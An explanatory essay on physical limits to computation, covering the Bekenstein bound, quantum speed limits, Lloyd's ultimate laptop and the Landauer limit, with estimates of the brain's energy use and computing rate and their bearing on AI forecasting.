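# Energy limits to computation in brains and machines: the Bekenstein bound, Merkle's estimate and their use in AI forecasting

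## Energy, information and the brain as a computer

A computer is a physical object that stores information in the states of matter, processes it by changing those states, and gives off heat as it works. In the second half of the twentieth century, physicists worked out the limits that the laws of nature place on each of these activities in any machine, whatever it is made of. Jacob Bekenstein found an upper limit on the information that a body of a given size and energy can hold, and Rolf Landauer calculated how much heat a computer must release, at minimum, when it erases information. The brain also processes information, using about as much power as a dim light bulb. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989) used the energy a nerve impulse requires to estimate how much computing the brain does.

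AI forecasters have used these results to reach opposite conclusions. Some conclude that human-level machines are far off, or that progress will soon reach a limit; others conclude that computing still has enormous room to grow. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can support, but do those limits show how intelligent machines can become, or when?

The quantities involved run from about 10^-21 to 10^50, so writers on the subject compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^15 is three orders of magnitude above 10^12. An error of a factor of two seldom changes an argument, but an error of three orders of magnitude usually does.

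### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information in one choice between two possibilities, such as 0 or 1. Ten on/off switches have 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings, and specifying one of them takes ten bits. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings and adds one bit. In general, a system with N possible states can hold log2 N bits, as the physicist Seth Lloyd sets out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000).

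Entropy applies the same count to matter. A vast number of molecular arrangements would give a cup of tea the same temperature and volume. Freiberger (2014), in *The limits of information*, gives the example of milk poured into tea. The milk and tea molecules start in separate regions and then mix, and entropy rises because far more arrangements count as "mixed" than as "separate". The formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Dividing S by k ln 2 converts it to bits. The result is the amount of information that someone who knows only the tea's large-scale properties would still need to determine where every molecule is and how it is moving.

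A limit on entropy is therefore also a limit on memory, because a device cannot store more bits than its distinguishable states can encode. Real devices come nowhere near using all their states. In *Information in the Holographic Universe*, published in Scientific American, Bekenstein gives the example of a silicon chip that carries a gigabyte of data, or about 10^10 bits. The chip's thermodynamic entropy at room temperature is about 10^23 bits. The entropy is so much larger because it covers the states of all the atoms and electrons, while the memory uses billions of atoms to record one 0 or 1. Lloyd points out that designers accept this waste because it makes chips reliable and possible to manufacture. The Bekenstein bound is higher still but, as Bekenstein told Freiberger, it is finite.

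### Operations

Any calculation breaks down into simple steps on bits. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The operation AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. Anyone who sees the output of a NOT can work out the input. But when an AND gives 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, so some information about the input is lost. The Landauer limit concerns this kind of loss.

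For larger steps the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, as significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s, the number of these per second, measures speed, and FLOP/J, the number per joule, measures efficiency. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, reports up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip. A watt is one joule per second, so this equals 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, or about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. The efficiency of leading chips has doubled roughly every two years, so a figure from 2024 will soon be out of date.

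The energy needed for a FLOP depends partly on the precision of the numbers involved. According to Stiefel and Coggan's *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), the supercomputer Frontier performs 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 million watts. This is 8 × 10^10 FLOP/J, about one-seventeenth of the H100's efficiency. Much of the gap arises because supercomputer rankings count operations on 64-bit numbers, while Epoch AI's figure is for 16-bit numbers.

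FLOP/s also leaves out memory and communication between parts of a machine. An arithmetic unit can't compute until its data arrives, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* suggests that in many large computers, moving information probably takes more resources than operating on it. It therefore proposes comparing brains and computers by the number of connections that signals cross each second. Merkle reasoned similarly in 1989, so he chose as his unit a distance that a nerve impulse travels.

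### Energy contained, energy lost as heat, power supplied

"Energy" has three meanings in this subject, and arguments go astray when a writer slides from one to another.

Almost all the energy in a piece of matter comes from its mass, according to Einstein's E = mc². A 1.4-kilogram brain contains about 1.3 × 10^17 joules, which would take some 200 million years to consume at 20 watts. The Bekenstein bound depends on this total energy and on the object's size. The quantum-mechanical limit on how many operations a system can perform per second also depends on the total energy. Both limits are extremely high for everyday objects. Lloyd explains that no laptop gets close to the speed limit because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its particles, which leaves only a tiny fraction for logic.

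A machine can use energy in a step without losing it, much as an electric car that brakes by running its motor as a generator returns some of the energy of its motion to the battery. The energy that the machine cannot recover leaves as heat. The Landauer limit sets a minimum for the heat released when a computer erases a bit, and it does not depend on how much energy the computer contains. Merkle's estimate also concerns heat, since it divides the brain's power by the energy that a nerve impulse dissipates.

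Power supplied is the rate at which a wall socket, a power station or a bloodstream delivers energy. Forecasts about data centres use this measure. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts and that the largest AI centres draw more than 100 megawatts. One hundred megawatts would power five million brains. Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the agency expects them to use about 3%, or around 950 terawatt-hours, in 2030.

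A utility can increase the energy supplied to chips, and a chip designer can reduce the heat per operation. People tend to treat energy supply and heat as one thing because nearly every joule supplied to an ordinary chip soon leaves as heat. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* tracks both the efficiency of AI hardware, which improves by about 40% a year, and the record power capacity of a single data centre, which has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a factor of 2.3 a year. If the record site always held the latest chips, its computing capacity would grow about threefold a year, mostly because of the extra power.

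The energy needed for a task can fall much faster than the energy per operation. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. Chips that improve by 40% a year cannot account for this on their own, so much of the rest must come from better software that does the same task with fewer operations.

### The brain's signals and its basic figures

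A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane move charged atoms (ions) in and out, so that at rest the inside is at about -60 millivolts relative to the outside. This voltage difference stores energy, like a charged battery. When incoming signals raise the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage spikes. The spike travels down the axon, and the pumps then use energy to restore the balance of ions. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath, myelin, with a gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap.

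At its far end the axon branches and meets other neurons at synapses, where a thin cleft separates the two cells. The spike lets calcium into the axon's terminal, which can trigger the release of molecules called neurotransmitters. These drift across the cleft and open channels in the receiving cell, which raises or lowers its voltage a little. The size of this effect depends on the strength of the synapse, which changes with experience. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), a signal that arrives at a synapse causes neurotransmitter release only about 20% of the time.

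The usual figure for the brain's power is 20 watts, which the review *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) also uses. Stiefel and Coggan give 12 watts, and Merkle took 25 from a textbook. Oxygen use gives a rough check. Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022) report in *Synapses* that an average adult brain consumes about 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute. Burning sugar yields about 20 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain gets close to 1,000 joules a minute, or 16 watts. That is a fifth of what the resting body uses, though the brain makes up only 2% of the body's weight.

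It is less clear how much of this power the brain uses for computation. Quanta Magazine reports a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who found that demanding mental tasks raise the brain's consumption by only about 5%, or one watt. The brain uses the other 95% even at rest, though much of this background activity is itself signalling. For grey matter, the tissue richest in synapses, Faria-Pereira and Morais cite an energy budget of 43% for transmission at synapses, 17% for spikes, 15% for holding neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage, and 25% for housekeeping such as building proteins. An earlier budget, for the rat, put spikes at 47% because it was based on the properties of squid axons. Vertebrate axons turned out to use far less energy.

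An estimate of 10^11 neurons is good enough here because the figures below all round to it, but the evidence behind it is thin. The mathematician Goriely (2024) recounts in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the round figure of 100 billion became standard around 1991 with no clear study to support it. The more exact-looking 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely calculates that four brains can only place the male average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later study of five elderly women gives 61 to 73 billion.

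Synapses are harder to count. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith found that most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all. Estimates of how often an average neuron fires vary even more. Quanta Magazine gives 4 times a second, AI Impacts gives 0.1 to 2, and Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1, partly because higher rates would require more energy than the brain has. Multiplying Carlsmith's range by the number of synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic signals per second. Merkle assumed 10^15 synapses and ten impulses a second, which gave him 10^16.

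None of this yields a speed in FLOP/s, because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic. The Open Philanthropy report compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge, which has no answer until someone says what the bricks are for. Studying the steel bridge may help to estimate how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that carries the same traffic, but it will not reveal the smallest number that a clever builder could manage with. Similarly, the brain can provide evidence that some amount of computing is enough for human abilities, but much weaker evidence about the minimum.

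### Bounds, estimates and engineering limits

Suppose a household has one kilowatt-hour of electricity, or 3.6 million joules, to boil water. Heating a litre from 20 °C to 100 °C takes about 335,000 joules, so the kettle's electric element can bring at most about 10.7 litres to the boil. This is a proved upper bound that follows from the conservation of energy and the properties of water, and no improvement in kettles can raise it.

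Someone who allows a quarter of a litre per cup, plus something for overfilling, might estimate that the household makes thirty cups of tea. The estimate is only as good as those guesses, and the true number may be higher or lower.

A kitchen socket delivers at most 3 kilowatts, so boiling a litre of water there takes at least about 112 seconds. This is an engineering limit that holds with the existing wiring, but an electrician can change it by installing a thicker cable.

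Even a proved bound depends on its premises. The 10.7-litre bound assumes an element that turns electricity into heat. A heat pump carries warmth in from outdoors, so it could heat more than 10.7 litres with the same kilowatt-hour without breaking any law of physics. Similarly, the Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, so it does not directly limit reversible computing, whose steps the machine can undo.

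Merkle's figure is an estimate for brains, not a general physical bound, although it is a maximum and rests on energy. It depends on measurements of nerve fibres and a judgement about how much of the brain's power goes into useful computation. Merkle thought it unlikely to be wrong by more than an order of magnitude. The hundred megawatts supplied to a large data centre are a practical limit, which constrains its operator only until someone builds another power line.

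## How much information and speed a lump of matter allows

The Bekenstein bound came out of a puzzle about black holes. The argument for it does not depend on what a memory is made of, so the bound applies to paper, silicon and brain tissue. The limits on speed come from quantum mechanics and are almost as general.

### A box lowered into a black hole

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. Seen from outside, it has only a mass, an electric charge and a spin, and physicists at first took its entropy to be zero. This conflicted with the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Bekenstein told Freiberger that a black hole seemed to be "some sort of trash can where to hide entropies". If a cup of tea fell into one, the tea's entropy would vanish from the world outside.

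In 1972 Bekenstein, still a graduate student, proposed that a black hole has an entropy of its own, proportional to the area of its horizon, the boundary from inside which nothing returns. Bekenstein thereby generalised the second law: the entropy of black holes plus the entropy of everything outside them never falls. Stephen Hawking had already shown that in classical physics this area never shrinks. Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, recounts that Hawking at first rejected the proposal, because a black hole with an entropy would also need a temperature and would have to radiate. In 1974 Hawking discovered, by a separate calculation, that quantum effects do make black holes radiate. This fixed the formula:

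S = kc³A/(4Għ)

Here A is the area of the horizon, c the speed of light, G Newton's gravitational constant and ħ the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

A box with radius R, total energy E and entropy S falls into a much heavier black hole of mass M that does not spin. The hole's horizon has a radius of 2GM/c², so its area is 16πG²M²/c⁴. If the hole gains a small mass δM, its entropy rises by 8πGkMδM/(ħc). This rise must be at least S, or the total entropy would fall.

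The most severe test of the law adds as little mass to the hole as possible. Dropping the box from far away would add all its energy. Lowering it slowly on a rope adds less, because the box's weight can drive a winch that recovers some of the energy. At a small distance d above the horizon, the box retains only a fraction dc²/(4GM) of its energy, as measured from far away.

If the box could hang right at the horizon, the winch would recover everything. The hole would gain no mass, and the box's entropy would disappear without any compensation. But the box has a size, and its centre can come no closer than R before its lower side enters the hole. The least mass it can add is therefore δM = ER/(4GM). Near a hole as heavy as the Sun, a box of 6.7 centimetres' radius would still bring about one part in 90,000 of its energy. With this δM, both G and M cancel, and the hole's entropy rises by 2πkRE/(ħc).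 The generalised second law then requires

S ≤ 2πkRE/(ħc)

This is the Bekenstein bound. Dividing by k ln 2 turns it into bits:

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

With E = mc², the Bekenstein bound comes to about 2.58 × 10^43 bits per kilogram of mass per metre of radius. Bousso considers it very significant that the gravitational constant G cancels out, because the bound then depends only on the system itself and not on gravity.

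### The bound for a brain

A 1.5-kilogram brain has a total energy of 1.35 × 10^17 joules. If it fits in a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, the bound is 2.58 × 10^43 × 1.5 × 0.067, or about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

The brain is mostly water, so the thermal entropy of 1.5 kilograms of water roughly indicates how much information it would take to specify the state of every molecule in the brain. Water at room temperature has an entropy of about 70 joules per kelvin per mole, according to standard tables. A mole of water weighs 18 grams, so 1.5 kilograms is 83 moles, with an entropy of about 5,800 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2, which is 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin, gives 6 × 10^26 bits, or about 12 bits per molecule. The Bekenstein bound is 4 × 10^15 times higher than this total.

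Storing a brain's memories takes far less information than describing every molecule in it. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, the top of the usual range, and the strength of each one stores five bits, the total is 5 × 10^15 bits. The Bekenstein bound is 5 × 10^26 times larger. Even if the synapse estimate were a million times too low, the bound would still be more than twenty orders of magnitude larger.

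The Bekenstein bound is loose for a brain because its energy term, E, includes the energy in the brain's mass. A brain would have to turn its atoms into something else to use that energy for memory. The bound is still finite, so it appears in arguments about whether a computer could in principle reproduce a mind.

Physicists also use a second limit, the holographic bound, which depends only on surface area. In bits it is πc³R²/(Għ ln 2), or about 8 × 10^67 for the same brain. Bekenstein points out in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that the original bound is much stronger for objects whose own gravity is weak. The two limits are equal for a black hole, whose entropy reaches both.

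### What do R, E and S mean?

Physicists argued about the thought experiment through the 1980s and 1990s, and it is not a proof. William Unruh and Robert Wald objected that a box hanging near a horizon sits in hot radiation, which pushes it upwards as water pushes up a boat. They argued that this buoyancy is enough to preserve the second law, so the law is no reason to believe the bound. Bekenstein answered that the buoyancy matters only when the box is about its own length from the horizon, and that the argument still gives a bound, with a coefficient somewhat larger than 2π.

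Other critics looked for objects that break the bound. Don Page imagined a sphere divided by n thin, perfectly conducting concentric shells. One photon could be in any of three wave patterns in any of the n gaps, so the entropy is k ln(3n), which grows with n. The photon's average energy hardly changes, so with enough shells the entropy exceeds the bound. Bekenstein replied that Page had left out the mass of the shells, which reflect light only if they contain enough charged particles. Once E includes the energy of that mass, 2πRE/(ħc) is more than 2n⁴. For a hundred shells, that is more than 200 million, while ln(3n) is under 6.

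So E must be the energy of a complete system, including its walls. That answers the counterexamples, but Bousso observes that it also makes it almost impossible to find a system that comes close to the bound, which risks becoming trivial. He also questions Bekenstein's choice of R, the radius of the smallest sphere around the object. An experimenter could lower a thin slab flat side down, so the bound ought to use the slab's thickness, which would make it much tighter. When Bousso raised this, Bekenstein said only that he had meant the bound as a "rule of thumb".

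Even the radius of a sphere is hard to define. In a hydrogen atom, the probability of finding the electron falls off with distance but never reaches zero, so strictly no finite sphere encloses the atom. Page (2018), in *The Bekenstein Bound*, proposes that a system lies within R if no measurement outside R could distinguish it from empty space. The bound can fail under this definition. Consider a region that is almost certainly empty but has a tiny probability q of containing a faint excitation. As q approaches zero, the region's energy shrinks in proportion to q, but its entropy shrinks more slowly, in proportion to q ln(1/q), so the ratio of entropy to energy grows without limit. In the case Page worked out, the violation begins when 2πRE/(ħc) drops below about 0.0001. This quantity is 1.8 × 10^42 for the brain, so the violation doesn't affect it.

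The number of particle species was a harder problem. If nature had n kinds of photon, a box with one photon of unknown kind would have an extra log2 n bits of entropy without any extra energy. With enough kinds, any bound that depends only on R and E must fail. Bekenstein cites numerical estimates that this would take around a billion species, far more than the few dozen particles that physicists know. He suggested that a world with so many species might not be physically consistent. That may be right, but it makes the bound depend on how many kinds of particle exist, which is an odd basis for a general law.

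### Casini's proof

The physicist Horacio Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, found definitions that avoid these problems, and proved the bound for them. In quantum theory, empty space has fluctuations, and the fluctuations on either side of any boundary are correlated. Someone who can measure only one side misses those correlations, and as a result the entropy of a region comes out infinite even if the region is empty. Donald Marolf, Djordje Minic and Simon Ross had proposed in 2003 to subtract the entropy of empty space. Casini adopted this. Let ρ be the density matrix of the region, a mathematical object that gives the probabilities of all measurements there, and let ρ₀ be the density matrix of the same region when empty. With entropy in units of k, the entropy that belongs to the object is

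ΔS = S(ρ) − S(ρ₀)

For the other side of the inequality, Casini replaced the product of R and E with a single quantity, ΔK. Any such ρ₀ can take the form e^(−K)/Z, which defines K, where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. ΔK is the average of K in the actual state minus its average in empty space. If the region is everything on one side of an imaginary flat wall, K is the energy at each point times its distance from the wall, summed over the region and multiplied by 2π/(ħc). An object whose centre is a distance R from the wall then has ΔK = 2πRE/(ħc), which is Bekenstein's expression.

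The proof uses the relative entropy of ρ and ρ₀, tr(ρ ln ρ) − tr(ρ ln ρ₀), which measures how easily someone could tell the two states apart by measurements in the region. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the states are identical. Substituting ln ρ₀ = −K − ln Z gives ΔK − ΔS, so ΔS can't exceed ΔK.

This also resolves the species problem. Extra species add to both the entropy of the object and the fluctuations of empty space, so the difference between them levels off. Bousso notes that for ordinary matter well inside the region, the subtraction gives the usual thermodynamic entropy, so the proof covers the cases relevant to brains and chips.

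Casini's version follows from existing quantum theory, so it places no new restriction on physics. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) also concludes that the bound relies only on quantum mechanics and special relativity, even though the thought experiment involves a black hole. A technical gap remained because density matrices for a region do not strictly exist in a full quantum field theory. *Comment on the Bekenstein bound* (2018) derives the bound without them.

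### Bits, qubits and zero-bits

The Bekenstein bound is a limit on entropy. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call its general reading as a limit on the information that matter can carry "folklore rather than established fact". They argue that "information" means different things for different tasks, and that entropy measures only some of them.

Hayden and Wang tested this reading on a communication channel. Alice, who is stationary and has access to all of space, sends a message by creating a particle of one of many species. Because Bob is accelerating, signals from part of space can never reach him, and he detects a faint warm glow, called Unruh radiation, that a stationary observer would not. This glow obscures Alice's signal. They calculated how much information Bob could receive per use of the channel. For both ordinary bits and qubits, their quantum counterparts,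 the amount obeyed a limit of Bekenstein's form, which depends on the signal's energy as Bob measures it.

Zero-bits violated the bound. A zero-bit is a weaker resource than a qubit. It lets the receiver check whether a quantum state matches a particular candidate, but not recover the state itself. Zero-bits survive noise much better than qubits do, and in this channel the number that Alice can send grows without limit as the number of species grows, however strong the glow. If Alice, like the receiver, is restricted to a limited region and energy budget, the bound holds for every type of information studied.

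The exception makes little difference for brains and computers, because they store ordinary bits. Hayden and Wang also review an earlier result by Bousso, which limits how many ordinary bits someone can read out by making measurements only inside a given region, however the bits were stored. This is probably the closest any theorem comes to the popular idea of a maximum memory.

### Limits on speed

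The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit on the speed of computation in 1962. Planck's constant, h = 2πħ, relates energy to frequency, and dividing the energy of a kilogram of matter by h gives c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Even a limit this high can rule out a calculation if the number of steps grows exponentially. At this limit, a computer as heavy as the Earth could perform about 10^75 steps per second. At one step per guess, it could try every possible 256-bit encryption key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take about 10^72 years.

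Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann's reasoning for misusing the uncertainty principle. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin gave the subject a sounder basis in 1998. *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* examines how quickly a quantum system can move from one state to another that a measurement could reliably distinguish from it. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. A device that holds a bit must move between orthogonal states when the bit flips from 0 to 1.

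A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies. Each part has a phase, like the hand of a clock, which turns at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes orthogonal to its starting point when the hands have spread out so that their contributions cancel. If the average energy is low, the hands turn slowly, and cancellation takes longer. To make this exact, Margolus and Levitin use the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which is true for all x from zero upwards. They apply it to the phase of each part and take the average. At the moment of cancellation the cosine and sine terms both average to zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and so

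t ≥ h/(4E) = πħ/(2E)

where E is the average energy above the lowest that the system can have. The system can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) such moves per second. For one kilogram, with all its mass-energy available, this is 5.4 × 10^50, exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

A system can reach this rate only by alternating between two states. If it has to run through a long sequence of different states, as a computer does, the maximum is half as high, about 3 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule. The brain uses 20 joules per second, and its synapses pass perhaps 10^15 signals per second, so it would be far below this limit even if its mass-energy were not counted.

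Some very small devices reach the limit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that a quantum computer's gates reach it, if E is the energy of the interaction that drives the gate. Conventional chips are much less efficient because each gate moves millions of electrons. Biological information processing is also far slower than the limit.

The theorem limits computing only if we also assume that every operation needs a move between orthogonal states. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that a quantum computer can avoid this limit. In Jordan's design, a quantum clock tracks the current step of a program with G steps. The clock starts in a superposition of a number of steps comparable to G, and idle steps at the beginning and end of the program keep this spread from disrupting the computation. As the clock advances, the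 whole machine passes through only about three orthogonal states, however long the program is. The number of operations per second at a given energy therefore grows with G without limit.

This does not make computers infinitely fast in practice. In its simplest form, the clock needs a qubit for every step, so a longer program needs a bigger machine. Jordan concludes that deriving a speed limit requires a further assumption about how densely hardware can store information or how fast signals can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) makes the same point about Lloyd's use of the theorem. The limit still holds for a conventional computer, because each gate brings the system to an orthogonal state.

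### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied the limits on speed and memory to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its energy is 9 × 10^16 joules, so by the Margolus–Levitin limit it can perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The total doesn't depend on how the machine divides up its work. If a million gates share the energy equally, each performs a millionth of the operations.

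Lloyd estimated the maximum memory from the state with the most entropy that one kilogram's worth of energy can take in a litre of space. This is roughly a gas of radiation, with no ordinary matter left. At that energy density its temperature is 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, and its entropy corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Lloyd compares the contents to a thermonuclear explosion, or "a little piece of the Big Bang", and remarks that packaging alone makes such a computer unlikely. Each bit could flip about 10^19 times a second. In the time light takes to cross the machine, each bit could flip some ten billion times, so nearly all of the machine's work would have to run in parallel.

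A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the Bekenstein bound for the same laptop is 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's figure is about 75 billion times smaller for the same mass and volume, because he counted the states of an actual substance. The Bekenstein bound is an upper limit, and Bekenstein's argument doesn't establish whether anything in a litre can approach it.

The energy needed to fit photons into a box explains the size of the gap. A photon fits only if its wavelength is no longer than roughly the size of the box, so it must have an energy of at least about ħc/R, here 5 × 10^-25 joules. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives RE/(ħc), which is Bekenstein's formula apart from a small factor. The laptop would come close to the bound if every photon could have the minimum energy and still carry a few bits. This is impossible because only a handful of wave patterns have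 such long wavelengths, and photons in the same pattern are interchangeable, so adding more of them creates hardly any new arrangements. A large memory needs many patterns, most of which have shorter wavelengths and therefore require more energy per photon. The average photon in the laptop has about 2 × 10^-14 joules, some forty billion times the minimum.

The entropy of radiation grows as E^(3/4)V^(1/4), where V is the volume. This is proportional to (RE)^(3/4), while the Bekenstein bound is proportional to RE, so radiation falls further below the bound as RE increases. A formula in Page gives the ratio of the two for a gas of photons as (128/(3645x))^(1/4), where x = 2πRE/(ħc). For the laptop, x is 1.1 × 10^42 and the ratio is 1.3 × 10^-11, which accounts for the whole factor of 75 billion. Adding other kinds of particle would narrow the gap only slightly, since Lloyd calculates that ten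 thousand times as many species would make the memory only ten times larger.

If the laptop were squeezed into a black hole, it would reach the bound, but only because the bound falls as its radius shrinks. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres and could hold 4 × 10^16 bits, not much more than the estimate for the brain's synapses.

Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and electrical forces between nuclei and electrons flipped the bits, the machine could perform about 10^40 operations per second. This is ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop, but the machine would not have to contain an explosion. Moving data in and out would still be slow. At 10^12 bits per second, reading even 10^23 bits one after another would take thousands of years.

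### Speeding up a computer with relativity

Relativity seems to offer a way around limits on speed, because time does not pass at the same rate for everyone. In the twin paradox, a twin who flies away and returns has aged less than the one who stayed at home. A traveller could therefore leave a computer at home and return a year later, by their own clock, to collect the results of a century's work. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, including certain rotating black holes, the computer could even run forever while the traveller waits a finite time. It could then solve problems that no ordinary computer can, such as deciding for any program whether it will ever stop.

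Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects defeat these schemes. In ordinary flat space the traveller has to accelerate, and acceleration brings the same Unruh radiation that interfered with Bob's signals. The harder the acceleration, the hotter the radiation. If the traveller can survive a temperature T for a time τ, the factor α by which the computer gains time obeys

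ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the right-hand side grows by 1.2 × 10^14 every second, so after one second the limit on α has about fifty trillion digits. Reaching that limit would take an acceleration of 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared, which would kill any real traveller long before the heat mattered. The result is important because it shows that the factor is finite.

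The schemes with infinite running time fail for related reasons. In one of them the computer has to withstand a constant temperature forever, so it will almost certainly meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it. Borsten and Kim point out that the Bekenstein bound has the same form as their limit on time. For a memory with N states, diameter D and energy E, the bound is ln N ≤ πED in units where ħ and c equal 1. The number of states corresponds to the time gained, and the diameter of the memory corresponds to the traveller's waiting time.

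Their limit is less secure than the Margolus–Levitin theorem. The flat-space formula comes from a direct calculation, but some of the black-hole cases depend on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. The limit also applies only to a traveller with a body. They leave out the case of a mind made purely of information, which could travel as a beam of light, for which no time passes.

### Energy held and energy lost

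These formulas don't require a system to lose any of the energy E that it contains. The fastest system in Margolus and Levitin's proof alternates between its two states indefinitely without giving off heat. So the figure of 5 × 10^50 operations per second doesn't measure how much electricity an operation needs, and a machine that runs far below every limit on speed and memory may still waste nearly all of its power.

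In Lloyd's account, the laptop has to give off heat only when it corrects errors. Correcting an error means erasing the wrong bit, which releases at least the heat set by the Landauer limit. At full speed, the laptop would overheat if it made more than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun, and would turn over its entire mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. The minimum heat per error depends on the temperature of the surroundings and the number of bits erased, neither of which appears in the Bekenstein bound or in the limits on speed.

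## The minimum energy cost of erasing a bit

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer explained why a computer that loses information must give off heat. He pictured a bit as a particle in a landscape of two valleys separated by a hill. The particle sits in the left valley for 0 and in the right valley for 1. An operation he called "restore to one" leaves the particle on the right, wherever it started. This erases the bit, because afterwards nobody can tell what its value was.

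If the operator knows that the bit is 0, setting it to 1 need not use any net energy. One force pushes the particle up the hill, and an opposing force on the far side recovers the energy as the particle rolls down. If the bit is already 1, the operator does nothing. But these are two different routines, and a computer's circuits normally apply the same routine whatever the data. Landauer showed that no single routine can handle both cases without friction. The laws of mechanics work equally well backwards in time, so if a frictionless routine brought both starting positions to the same final state, the reversed routine would take one starting state to two different outcomes, which is impossible. The device therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

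### How much heat

For every physical state of the device that counts as a 0, there is a similar one that counts as a 1. A bit that could be either therefore has twice as many possible states as a bit that is certainly 1. Since entropy is k ln W, halving the number of states W lowers the entropy by k ln 2, or 0.693k. The total entropy of the computer and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

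Q ≥ kT ln 2

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, it is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. At 310 kelvin, body temperature, it is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules.

The limit does not depend on the device's size or material. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes the principle as little more than a rewriting of the definition of temperature, which is the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Cooling the computer lowers the limit but doesn't reduce the total energy required. At 77 kelvin, the boiling point of nitrogen, an erasure could release as little as 7.4 × 10^-22 joules, but even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy pumping that heat into a warm room to bring the total back to 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.

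Landauer warned that his reasoning did not guarantee that any device could reach the minimum. In 2012 physicists in Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern tested whether one could, using a glass bead about two micrometres wide, suspended in water. Laser light held the bead in one of two neighbouring wells, which represented the two values of a bit. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead's motion to calculate how much heat it gave to the water. Quick erasures released more heat than the minimum, but when each erasure took tens of seconds, the average heat levelled off close to kT ln 2.

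### The general form

Landauer's figure applies to a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If every bit in a row is known to be 0, a procedure designed for that case can turn them all to 1 with no minimum energy requirement. According to the physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), physicists have since derived a more general rule that also covers noisy computations. For a computer that releases its heat into surroundings at a single temperature, the minimum energy required is kT times the drop in entropy, with entropy in units of k.

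An AND gate shows how this works. If its four possible input pairs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits of entropy. The output is 0 three-quarters of the time, so it carries only 0.81 bits. The gate loses 1.19 bits on average, and the minimum heat is 1.19 kT ln 2, or 3.4 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin. (Landauer worked through an equivalent case, but he gave the result as 1.18 kT, which mistakes the number of bits for a multiple of kT.)

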